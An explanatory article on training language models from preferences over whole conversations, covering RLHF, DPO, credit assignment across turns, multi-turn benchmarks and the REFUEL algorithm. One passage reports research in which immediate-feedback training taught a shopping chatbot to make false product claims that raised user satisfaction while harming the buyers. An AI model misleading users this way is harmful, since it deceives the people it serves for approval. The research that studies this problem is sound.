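# Training language models on preferences over whole conversations: single-turn comparisons and self-play equilibria

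## How language models are trained from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements of their outputs. A judge picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the preferred one more likely. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is still one stage of training a chat model. However, people mostly use these models in conversations or as agents that make a series of tool calls, where the value of a response often depends on what comes later. Since 2024, several research groups have therefore trained models on comparisons of whole conversations. Some have also dropped the numerical score central to the standard method and instead look for an equilibrium between copies of the model that compete for the judge's approval.

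A language model starts out as a predictor of text. It produces one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at first it can do little more than continue the text it receives. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the untuned version of Llama 3.1 405B produced the name George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later training stages, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped. The first of those stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from the resulting model.

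### From comparisons to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Developers take a prompt x and sample two responses from the fine-tuned model. A judge, either a person or another language model, says which is better. Judges disagree, so the theory treats a preference as a probability. When Rafailov and colleagues had people compare summaries, two people picked the same one 65% of the time if the systems were close in quality, and 87% of the time if one system was clearly worse.

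Write P(y ≻ y') for the chance that the judge prefers response y to response y'. The next step is to fit a reward model r, which gives each response a score. The Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a statistics paper of 1952, connects scores to preferences:

P(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If y has a score of 2.0 and y' a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the judge should prefer y in about 82 comparisons out of 100. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference.

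Developers estimate the scores by minimising the loss −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the whole set of comparisons, where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. With the scores above, a judge who picks y adds 0.20 to the loss, and a judge who picks y' adds 1.70, which pushes the two scores closer together. Developers usually discard the strength of each preference. According to Lambert, some early projects let people answer on an eight-point scale and then reduced each answer to a win or loss. The formula also assumes that all responses can be ranked on a single scale, which is false when preferences are circular.

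The last step trains the model itself, here called the policy, π: the rule that gives each possible response a probability, given the conversation so far. The goal is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − α KL(π ‖ μ),

the average score of the policy's responses minus a penalty. The reference policy μ is the fixed starting model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and α sets the weight of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only for text similar to what the judges saw, and without a brake the policy may collapse into a handful of high-scoring answers.

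The exact solution to this problem is a policy that multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/α) and rescales so that the total is 1. Suppose y and y' are the only possible responses, with their scores of 2.0 and 0.5, and the reference policy produces y 20% of the time. With α = 1, the best policy produces y 53% of the time. With a stronger penalty (α = 3), the figure is 29%, and with a weaker one (α = 0.5), it is 83%. A real model has far too many possible responses for this calculation, so developers use a reinforcement learning algorithm, traditionally proximal policy optimization (PPO), which samples responses and gradually makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

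The penalty is no longer universal. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a final reinforcement learning stage that omits the penalty, calls the omission "a common practice", and reports no resulting instability. Many of the rewards in that stage came from programs that check mathematics or run code, which are harder to exploit than a learned score. The algorithms for whole conversations discussed below mostly keep the penalty, and their proofs rely on it.

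### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the best policy:

r(x, y) = α log [π(y | x) / μ(y | x)] + α log Z(x).

The awkward term is Z(x), the rescaling factor, which involves a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt and is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the policy and the reference policy:

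−log σ( α log [π(y_w | x) / μ(y_w | x)] − α log [π(y_l | x) / μ(y_l | x)] ).

At the start of training, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69, which corresponds to a 50% probability for each response being preferred. If α is 0.1 and training has since raised the log-probability of the winning response by 2 and lowered that of the losing response by 3, the bracket is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The winning response then has a 62% probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.47. Pairs that the policy still orders wrongly have the most influence on the next update. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the loss still includes the KL penalty implicitly, through the reference policy.

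The DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting, with the language model GPT-4 as judge. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, which was small even for 2023. DPO needs only a fixed set of comparisons and ordinary supervised training, which explains much of its popularity.

### One decision or many

Everything so far treats the task as one decision. The model responds to a prompt, the response receives a score, and the episode ends. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a contextual bandit, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because the learner sees some context, takes one action and receives a reward. In Lambert's comparison, RLHF lacks ordinary reinforcement learning's transition from one situation to the next, because the next prompt comes from a dataset and doesn't depend on the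 last response. A survey for statisticians with the same title as his book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), likewise notes that many methods treat prompts as independent.

A language model writes a response as a long series of decisions, one per token, with nothing intervening between them. Each new token joins the text before it. For this reason, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that the usual token-by-token account of training for reasoning problems behaves like a contextual bandit. A conversation differs because another participant writes part of the text.

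A conversation of several turns is best described as a Markov decision process, a series of situations in which each choice affects, but does not fully determine, the next situation. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) defines such a process for conversations of H turns, with single-response RLHF as the special case H = 1.

Suppose a student tells an automated tutor that she added 1/2 and 1/3 and got 2/5. Her message is the first history, x_1. In its response, y_1, the tutor asks whether 2/5 is larger or smaller than 1/2. Her reply completes the first turn. The second history, x_2, consists of her opening message, the tutor's question and her reply. The tutor gives a second response, y_2, the student tries a new sum on her own, and the conversation ends after H = 2 turns. Its result is 1 if she gets the new sum right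 and 0 otherwise.

The step from x_1 to x_2 is a transition. The new history includes the tutor's words unchanged, so only the student's reply is random. Suppose 70% of students notice that their total is smaller than one of the numbers they added, and the other 30% are confused. A different question might change these odds, but the tutor cannot choose the reply. For an agent with tools, the tool's output replaces the reply. The result can also be an event. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), which studies conversations with customers, lists a purchase or a resolved issue.

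The Q-function, written Q(x_h, y_h), is the expected final result of giving response y_h at history x_h and then following a certain policy to the end. If the tutor's present policy gets 90% of the students who noticed to a correct sum, and 40% of the confused ones, then

Q(x_1, y_1) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

The value of a response depends on both the response and the policy that follows it. Suppose that when a student is confused, the tutor is equally likely to rephrase its question, which works 20% of the time, or draw two bars, which works 60% of the time. These average to the 40% success rate. If the tutor always drew the bars, the value of the opening question would rise to 0.81, even though the question itself would be the same.

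Suppose the student is confused, the tutor repeats its question, and she fails the sum. The whole conversation gets a single score of 0. Working out which turn is to blame is called credit assignment, and it is easy if we know the Q-values. The expected score was 0.75 after the tutor's opening question, fell to 0.4 after the student's reply, which the tutor did not control, and fell again to 0.2 when the tutor repeated itself, so the tutor's second response is at fault. In real training nobody knows these values, and an algorithm must estimate them from finished conversations.

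### Fitting conversations into the single-turn mould

Developers have long had conversational data, but they have usually converted it into single-turn comparisons. The standard example is the helpful-and-harmless dataset from the AI company Anthropic, which Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO. It contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an assistant, each ending in two alternative responses and a label marking the better one. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual conversion, in which everything before the final response becomes one long prompt and training adjusts only the final response, y_H. In the tutoring case, the prompt would be x_2, the judge would compare two versions of y_2, and training would not adjust the opening question. Rafailov and colleagues tested their dialogue model only on examples with a single exchange, so their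 dialogue result does not measure performance in longer conversations.

Some projects collect a preference at every response and continue the conversation from the preferred one. This yields more data, but developers train on it in much the same way. As Lambert describes it, they unroll the conversation into several prompts, one for each response, and exclude the earlier turns from the loss, so three turns become three separate one-step problems. Existing software works without modification, but the model trains on histories it did not write, with labels from judges who did not see the later turns.

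In the September 2026 version of his book, Lambert still describes preference data as normally covering only the final prompt. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TurnWise*, find that published training recipes consist mainly of single-turn data. *Olmo 3* lists 259,922 prompts in the DPO stage of its chat model, of which 10,000 (just under 4%) are multi-turn, all of them synthetic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the same breakdown for the 7-billion-parameter model, and adds that for 125,000 of the other pairs, the developers counted a large model's output as better than a small model's without judging the individual responses. The supervised stage does include longer interactions, among them 200,000 simulated tool-use runs, 42% of which have several user turns, but in that stage the model learns by imitating examples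 rather than from comparisons.

Multi-turn preference pairs can be made from single-turn ones. Graf and colleagues start from an ordinary prompt, have GPT-4.1 write related or reworded user messages, and place these before it. The original prompt stays last so that its existing preference pair remains usable. They added 20,000 synthetic conversations to the training data, some made this way and some by letting a model talk to itself. GPT-4.1 then compared the model's responses at the end of a conversation with its responses to the same request without the earlier turns. The end-of-conversation responses won 35.0% of the time without the extra data and 44.2% with it, while scores on single-turn tests of knowledge and instruction-following hardly changed. Preference pairs with multi-turn contexts helped much less in an earlier experiment, *AIR* (2025), adding 0.7 points on the second turn of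 the benchmark MT-Bench. In the *TurnWise* test, another model writes the earlier responses, which stay fixed. The test can therefore show that a model handles a long history better, but not that its own early responses lead to a good conversation.

The Anthropic dialogues are also still in use. The training mixture in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) includes 115,396 samples from the helpful portion, about one in seven of the total.

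These accounts come partly from the same people. Lambert is a co-author of *TurnWise*, and most of his co-authors on that paper work at the institute behind Olmo 3. All the figures concern models with published training recipes. The companies behind the leading commercial models have not released full details of their training, so it is unknown how far they still rely on last-turn comparisons.

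## Why comparing single responses misjudges a conversation

Judging a response without seeing the later turns does little harm when the response is all the user needs, but it does more harm when a response, like a clarifying question, is only a step towards a later one.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a meeting forward by two hours. Of the users who write this, 60% want the meeting earlier and 40% want it later. An assistant that acts at once guesses "earlier" and succeeds 60% of the time. If it first asks which the user means, its success depends on how well it uses the reply. A strong model then succeeds 90% of the time and a weak model 60%.

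Suppose a judge compares two complete conversations with independent outcomes, one in which the assistant acted directly and one in which it asked a question first. The judge always prefers a success to a failure. If both succeed, the judge prefers the conversation with the question 30% of the time, because the user had to send an extra message. If both fail, the judge prefers each half the time.

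| Outcome | Asking wins | Chance, strong model | Contribution | Chance, weak model | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 30% | 54% | 16.2% | 36% | 10.8% |
| Only asking succeeds | 100% | 36% | 36.0% | 24% | 24.0% |
| Only acting directly succeeds | 0% | 6% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Both fail | 50% | 4% | 2.0% | 16% | 8.0% |
| Total | | 100% | **54.2%** | 100% | **42.8%** |

If q is the success rate after asking, the asking conversation wins a share of 0.2 + 0.38q, which passes 50% when q is about 0.79. The strong model is above this threshold and should ask, while the weak one is below it and should answer directly. Both models word the question the same way, and the direct answer too, so a judge who sees only the first responses gives the same verdict for both models and is wrong about one of them.

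### What the judge cannot see

Lang and colleagues describe a seller who opens with a very high price. That response looks like a mistake on its own, but it may be part of a strategy that leads to a better sale. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that judging one turn at a time is also why models rarely ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. Annotators may prefer an answer that looks complete, even if it rests on a guess, to a clarifying question.

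To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues compared two sources of labels for the same candidate responses. They used short factual questions to which several annotators had given different answers, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. A model proposed six clarifying questions for each factual question. For each clarifying question, a second model replied as each user, a third model gave a final answer, and the researchers counted how many users got the answer they wanted. The clarifying question that satisfied more users won the comparison. The other labels came from a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million single-turn comparisons, which ranked the same candidates without seeing any replies. The researchers then ran a separate round of DPO on each set of labels.

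The table gives F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 rises as a system finds more of the expected answers and falls as it gives more wrong ones.

| Base model | Before preference training | Single-turn labels | Labels from simulated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The single-turn labels helped Llama 2 and made almost no difference to the other two. The labels from simulated replies did better by 4.4 to 5.6 points.

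Some of that gain may come from access to the correct answers rather than from seeing future turns. The simulated labels used the annotators' answers, much as the final test did, while the reward model was a general-purpose one without access to them. The simulated users may also have given away hints. On the 788 questions with only one accepted answer, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it asked a clarifying question first, although there was supposedly nothing to clarify. The simulated user had access to the expected answer. Zhang and colleagues threw out replies that contained it, but the remaining replies could still hold hints that a real user could not give, and training could then favour questions that draw out those hints.

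Learning when to ask a clarifying question was harder than learning what to ask. A version of Llama 2 that could either ask or answer directly gave direct answers to 44% of the questions and reached an F1 of 24.3. Randomly choosing the same share of questions to answer directly gave an F1 of 23.4.

A judge can also be wrong about the future because the response itself is misleading. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies chatbots that advise shoppers. Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and can learn about the products only from the chatbot. Buying nothing is worth 0, buying an unsuitable product is worth −1, and buying the cheapest suitable one is worth 1. If the chatbot falsely claims that a cheap set has 8K, the customer may be 90% sure of it and value the purchase at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, although its true value is −1. Feedback given at this point favours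 the false claim, whereas feedback given after the television arrives does not, because the customer can then see the set's actual resolution.

Liang and colleagues call feedback given before the consequences are known foresight, and feedback given afterward hindsight. Waiting for real consequences is slow and could harm people, so their method has a language model simulate what the customer buys and whether it meets the customer's needs. The judge sees this simulation before giving feedback. In their simulations, training Llama 2 7B on immediate feedback raised satisfaction while the true value of the purchases fell below zero, whereas training it on simulated hindsight raised both.

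They then ran a study in which 200 people shopped in ten scenarios with help from one of two versions of Llama 3 8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on simulated hindsight. Participants rated the chatbot on a five-point scale after making their decision, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| Training feedback | First rating | Rating in hindsight | Average true value | Regretted the decision |
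|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The chats were narrow, with prewritten responses and a choice of three actions at each step. Even so, the near tie in first ratings is striking. Participants gave those ratings after the whole chat, but the consequences came later, so comparing complete conversations would not have been enough to reveal the difference.

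### A label depends on how the model plays later turns

Suppose the developers of the meeting assistant do let judges see complete conversations, but collect all their comparisons while the model is still weak. Asking wins 42.8% of the time, so training makes the model act directly more often. Later, other training teaches it to use replies properly, and its success rate after asking rises from 60% to 90%. Asking should now win 54.2% of comparisons, but the dataset still favours acting directly, which the judges were right to prefer when the model was weaker.

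Training on the old labels can also keep a model from improving enough to make those labels wrong. A model that has learned not to ask questions gets few replies during training, so it has little chance to get better at using them. It might never reach the 79% success rate at which asking becomes worthwhile. If training started from the strong model, the same procedure would encourage questions and provide plenty of practice.

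Collecting new comparisons from the current model avoids stale labels, whether the judge compares single responses or whole conversations. Reusing a dataset made with another model reintroduces the problem, because the two models may differ in how well they follow up.

In the clarifying-question experiment, a separate model gave the final answers, both for labeling and in the main test. When Zhang and colleagues used one model for both asking and answering, F1 fell from 32.8 to 28.7 for Llama 2, from 36.5 to 34.6 for Llama 3 and from 33.9 to 31.4 for Gemma. That fits the argument, since a question helps less when the model makes poorer use of the reply. But merging the models also changed the questions, so the drop does not measure the effect of stale labels alone.

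### Histories that another model wrote

Last-turn training takes its conversation histories from a dataset, but in use the model has to continue from its own phrasing, assumptions and mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift, and it can occur even when the labels are accurate and up to date.

Suppose a model responds badly to 5% of clean histories and to 50% of histories that contain an earlier error. If one training history in ten contains an error, its average failure rate in training is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%. If the model's own errors appear in four histories out of ten in use, the rate rises to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 50% = 23%. The model handles each kind of history as well as it did in training, but it encounters histories with errors more often, and last-turn training included few of them.

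Imitation learning researchers have known about this problem since at least 2011. Gao and colleagues apply the argument to conversation, pointing out that low training error does not guarantee good performance once the model takes part. They sample new conversation histories from the current model in every round of training.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) measure the effect fairly cleanly in *Found in Conversation*. They trained models on maths word problems in which the user reveals one fact at a time. In the first stage, the model learned from examples to wait or ask until it had all the facts. In the second, it learned to give the same final answer that its original version gives when it receives every fact in a single prompt. The second stage adjusted only the final response, so it was last-turn training in that respect. The researchers varied the source of the earlier responses.

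Llama 3.1 8B solved 44.7% of these problems before training and 55.6% after the first stage. After the second stage, it solved 60.0% when the earlier responses in training came from a fixed collection and 71.7% when the model wrote them itself. Most of the second stage's benefit therefore depended on training with the model's own earlier responses. The comparison covers one model and about 100 test problems, with ten runs of each.

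### Conversations that never reach the same history

Suppose the meeting assistant from the earlier example has moved the meeting to the wrong time and the user complains. Developers collect two responses to the complaint. In one, the assistant apologises and corrects the time, and in the other it insists that it was right. The judge picks the apology, and training makes apologies more likely. Nothing in this comparison shows that asking a question at the start could have prevented the complaint.

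The gap arises because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Suppose the apology has a Q-value of 0.3 and the denial 0.1. In a conversation where the assistant asked first, the two responses available at the next turn have Q-values of 0.9 and 0.7. If the judge's scores equal the Q-values, the better response wins with probability σ(0.2), about 55%, in both conversations. More comparisons within either history therefore can't be used to tell that the second conversation is going much better.

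Comparing two opening responses can show which leads to the better conversation, provided the label takes later turns into account. When preferences are circular, however, there may be no consistent scores to recover. Suppose conversations that continue with response A beat those that continue with response B 55% of the time, but against conversations that opened with a clarifying question, A wins 40% and B wins 50%. A judge who compares A with B will correctly prefer A, even though B does better against the clarifying question. The Bradley-Terry model can't represent these preferences, because it requires the response with the higher score to do better against every opponent. Lang and colleagues allow for such preferences by measuring each response against complete conversations that start again from the opening prompt, including those that never reach the history the response continues.

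### How much accuracy models lose over several turns

The best-known measurements come from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. For example, in a maths problem about a boy making snowballs, the user first asks how long he needs to get ready, and only later says how many he makes per hour, how many he wants and how fast they melt. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, and ran each instruction ten times in each format.

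When models received an instruction in pieces over several turns, they scored on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. In a control condition, models received all the pieces in one prompt as a list. Their scores averaged 95.1% of those with the full instruction, so rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1 scored 91.7 on maths with the full instruction, 89.7 with the list and 70.7 over several turns. On database queries, it scored 93.0, 86.5 and 46.0.

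Much of the loss was in consistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues measured what the model can do on a good run by the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability by the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Over several turns, the good-run score fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces produced the effect.

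The simulated user rationed information more strictly than real users usually do, which made the task harder. The task was easier in other ways, because a conversation counted as a success as soon as any attempt was correct, and the user always supplied everything needed in the end. The researchers checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that errors in the simulation had put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of them.

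Newer models still lose accuracy. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a repeat of the test by Laban's team, in which the average loss was 33%, down from 39%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) makes the user less predictable. Its simulated users add details, change earlier ones and switch between related tasks. Each kind of change happens twice, so a conversation has up to seven turns. Because the last turn always leads to the original task, the original test can grade the result without a language model as judge. The table shows accuracy with the complete task in one prompt, then accuracy in the changing conversation.

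| Task | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Maths word problems | 99.0% → 80.5% | 98.0% → 82.0% |
| Database queries | 80.0% → 71.0% | 75.0% → 72.0% |
| Web research | 65.0% → 57.0% | 51.0% → 40.0% |
| Software repair | 86.0% → 80.0% | 86.0% → 84.0% |

The fall in maths is notable because both models solve these primary-school problems almost perfectly in one turn. The software test had only 50 tasks, so Gemini's drop there is a single task. DeepSeek V3.2 lost nothing on that test, while GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up the 100 tool calls allowed per turn, mostly on searching through files. Running out of tool calls is a different failure from losing track of what the user wants.

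### Whether single-turn training is to blame

These tests compare ways of giving a task to a finished model, not ways of training it, so a large loss is weak evidence about its cause.

Laban and colleagues found that, within conversations, models offer full solutions too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then keep relying on their own wrong attempts. They also write at length and neglect what the user said in the middle turns. We would expect premature answers if judges had been rewarding responses that look complete, and Chen and colleagues blame standard training for reinforcing the habit. But a model could also pick it up by imitating examples in which every request is complete from the start.

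Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute more of the performance loss to the exchange between user and model. The simulated users in the original test are passive and do not object when the model assumes something false. Liu and colleagues rewrote the user's input to make the intention clearer and recovered much of the lost performance. This suggests that some of the loss comes from how the model receives the information, and that a developer can reduce it without changing the training.

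Restating the information solves only part of the problem. When Laban and colleagues had the user repeat every detail in a final message, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, but it scored 90.9 when given the same details in a fresh prompt. The remaining difference probably comes from the earlier conversation, which still contains the model's mistaken attempts. This is at least the kind of history in which covariate shift would hurt performance.

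The two-stage training by Chen and colleagues closed between 75% and 100% of the gap on maths for five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, without using preference comparisons. The models could already solve the problems but lacked the habits needed to do so over several turns. This is evidence against the idea that conversation-level comparisons are the only remedy. It doesn't show where the bad habits came from, since training can correct them without addressing their original cause. The synthetic conversations in *TurnWise* also helped, even though that data compared single responses, so part of the weakness may come from a shortage of multi-turn text in training.

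Better evidence about causes comes from experiments that change the training. Zhang and colleagues changed whether the label reflected later turns, Liang and colleagues changed when the judge gave feedback, and Chen and colleagues changed who wrote the history. In each case, the model did better when training took account of more than the single response. These experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters on narrow tasks, and the users were mostly simulated. Lang and colleagues' tests in a simulated classroom, discussed below, compare single-turn and whole-conversation training more directly.

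Researchers don't know how much of the 39% loss comes from single-turn preference training. To find out, they would need to measure the loss in the same model before and after that stage, then repeat the stage with conversation-level labels. Laban et al. and Tack et al. tested only finished models.

### When a single-turn comparison is good enough

Suppose instead that 95% of the people who ask to move a meeting forward want it earlier, so acting directly succeeds 95% of the time. By the same calculation as before, the conversation that begins by asking wins only 30.4% of comparisons for the strong model and 21.1% for the weak one. A judge who sees only the first responses and prefers the one that acts directly is right for both models. Most requests are probably closer to this case than to the earlier one, which would explain why single-turn training works as well as it does.

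A judge does not have to see the rest of the conversation if its rankings agree with how the conversation would turn out. Suppose each final result has a score, and at every history the judge prefers the response with the higher Q-value under the current policy. Then, by a standard result in reinforcement learning, making the preferred responses more likely cannot lower the expected score. This condition holds trivially when the conversation ends after one response. It also comes close to holding in what Laban and colleagues call episodic conversations, where each turn sets a task that can be graded separately, such as translating one paragraph and then another. Factual errors and broken code are usually bad whatever comes next, so a judge can spot them without reading later turns.

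Where later turns do matter, developers can sometimes keep the single-turn format and improve the labels. Zhang and colleagues still used ordinary DPO on pairs of single responses, and changed only how they decided the winner of each pair. This is much simpler than training on whole conversations, though it requires a believable simulation of the user.

Single-turn comparisons also take little work, because nobody has to continue the conversation, and they are precise, because the label applies to one response instead of spreading credit or blame over all H of them. When whole conversations are compared, chance events in later turns also add noise to the result. In the first version of the meeting example, asking is the right choice for the strong model but wins only 54.2% of the time. It would take about 570 comparisons for that margin over 50% to reach two standard errors. If a judge can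 recognise the better response on sight and picks it 80% of the time, about a dozen are enough.

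## Learning from whole conversations with a reward model

A judgement of a complete conversation takes the later turns into account, but it is a single verdict on H responses. In one family of methods, a reward model, usually fitted to comparisons beforehand, gives the finished conversation a numerical score. The training algorithm must then determine how much each response contributed to that score.

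The simplest approach gives every response in a conversation the final score. In the tutoring example, if the tutor opened well but failed because it repeated itself, the good opening would be penalized as much as the repetition. Over many conversations, the good opening would still have a higher average score because it leads to success more often. Suppose the tutor's opening question has a Q-value of 0.75, and stating the rule for adding fractions has one of 0.55. Each conversation ends in a 1 or a 0, so it takes about 44 conversations with each opening before the gap of 0.2 reaches two standard errors. The policy has to learn such distinctions at every turn, and most histories never occur twice.

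### Predicting the result with a critic

Actor-critic methods reduce this noise with a second network, the critic, which predicts the final result from the conversation so far. The actor is the policy. If the tutor uses its two openings equally often, the expected result at the start is 0.65. A critic with accurate values predicts 0.75 after the tutor asks its question, so the question receives a credit of +0.10 even in a conversation that later fails.

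The critic is often about as large as the policy, and training needs memory for both. Whenever the policy changes how it handles later turns, the critic's predictions also become slightly out of date, and errors in those predictions push the policy in the wrong direction. Gao and colleagues give memory and instability as their reasons for doing without a critic. They also left PPO, which relies on one, out of their experiments because of the resources it needs, so those experiments don't show whether a critic would have done better. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, by Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, uses a critic in its algorithm for conversations despite these drawbacks.

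### Two endings for the same history

REFUEL, short for "regressing the relative future", is the method that Gao and colleagues propose instead. It replaces the critic with a second conversation:

1. The current policy, π_t, holds a conversation with a simulated user.
2. The algorithm picks a turn h at random and goes back to the history x_h.
3. The policy gives a second response, y'_h, to that history and plays the conversation to the end again.
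4. A reward model scores both finished conversations, giving R and R'.

The two conversations are identical up to x_h, and the same policy and simulated user continue both, so the expected values of R and R' are Q(x_h, y_h) and Q(x_h, y'_h). R − R' is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference between the Q-values, though a single estimate can be far off. For the tutor's two openings, R − R' averages 0.2, but it is 1 in about 34% of pairs, −1 in 14% and 0 in the rest.

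In practice the method needs a simulated user, because a person can't return to the second turn of a conversation and forget what came next. A language model can restart from any history, since the history is only text in its input.

The next step is to turn the difference into a change in the policy. In each round, REFUEL looks for the policy that maximises

E[Q(x_h, y_h)] − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t).

This resembles the RLHF objective, but the Q-value replaces the score of a single response, and the penalty applies to straying from the previous round's policy instead of a fixed reference. The exact solution is also familiar:

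π_{t+1}(y_h | x_h) = π_t(y_h | x_h) · exp(η Q(x_h, y_h)) / Z(x_h).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(x_h, y_h) = (1/η) ( ln [π_{t+1}(y_h | x_h) / π_t(y_h | x_h)] + ln Z(x_h) ).

As in DPO, the normalising constant Z(x_h) is the same for both responses, because y_h and y'_h answer the same history. Subtracting the equation for y'_h from the one for y_h therefore removes it. Write D for what remains on the policy's side:

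D = ln [π(y_h | x_h) / π_t(y_h | x_h)] − ln [π(y'_h | x_h) / π_t(y'_h | x_h)].

For the ideal next policy, D/η equals the difference between the two Q-values. REFUEL puts the observed R − R' in place of that unknown difference and minimises the average of

( D/η − (R − R') )².

Least-squares regression fits the average of a noisy target, so with enough pairs the luck in individual conversations evens out.

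Suppose the tutor gives each opening half the time, and η = 5. Before the update, D is 0 and the average loss is 0.475. The loss is lowest when D/η = 0.2, so D = 1. The tutor then asks the question 73% of the time and states the rule the other 27%. The average loss is now 0.435 and can't fall further, because the rest comes from chance in the conversations. With η = 1, the same data would lead the tutor to ask the question only 55% of the time.

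REFUEL only has to learn how much the next response matters, whereas a critic also has to learn how well the conversation is going. Gao and colleagues prove that REFUEL can therefore succeed under weaker conditions than natural policy gradient, an older reinforcement learning method. REFUEL still assumes that every conversation has a score, so it can't represent circular preferences.

### The guarantee and what it assumes

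Let J(π) be the expected final score of a policy, and let π* be any policy we would like to match. After T rounds, at least one of the policies produced along the way satisfies, up to constant factors,

J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ H √(1/T) + H √(C_s C_y ε).

Here ε is the regression's average squared error in predicting differences between Q-values. C_s is the largest ratio between how often π* reaches a history and how often the trained policy does. C_y is the same ratio for the probability of a response.

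The theorem assumes coverage, meaning that both ratios stay finite in every round. If π* asks a clarifying question 20% of the time at some history and the current policy does so 0.1% of the time, C_y is at least 200. If the current policy never asks, C_y is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing. The meeting assistant had the same problem when it stopped asking questions and so never learned to use the replies. REFUEL learns from the responses its own policy generates and doesn't seek out untried ones, which is why Gao and colleagues don't claim that it finds the best possible policy.

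The bound is loose even with good coverage. For five turns, with both ratios at 10 and ε at 0.0001, the second term is about 0.35 when calculated with the constant from the proof, and the result being bounded only ranges from 0 to 1. The theorem also assumes that training starts from a uniformly random policy, unlike any real chat model, and the main experiment ran for only two rounds. The bound is more useful for showing what can go wrong than for predicting performance.

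### How REFUEL performed

Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B simulating the user. Conversations began with prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, and ran for up to five turns. At each turn, the larger model read the dialogue and wrote the user's next question. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored the finished conversations. GPT-4 then compared the trained model's conversations with those of the original Llama 3 8B on 500 test prompts.

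The baselines combined three single-turn algorithms with several ways of collecting data. Those that used REBEL, an earlier algorithm from the same group, make the cleanest comparison because REBEL has the same regression loss. The table gives percentage win rates against the original model.

| Model or training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
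| REBEL, last turn only, histories from the dataset | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, last turn only, the model's own histories | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, any turn, histories from the dataset | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, after two rounds | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 57.8 | 57.8 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 54.0 | 55.4 |
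| Llama 3.1 70B, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

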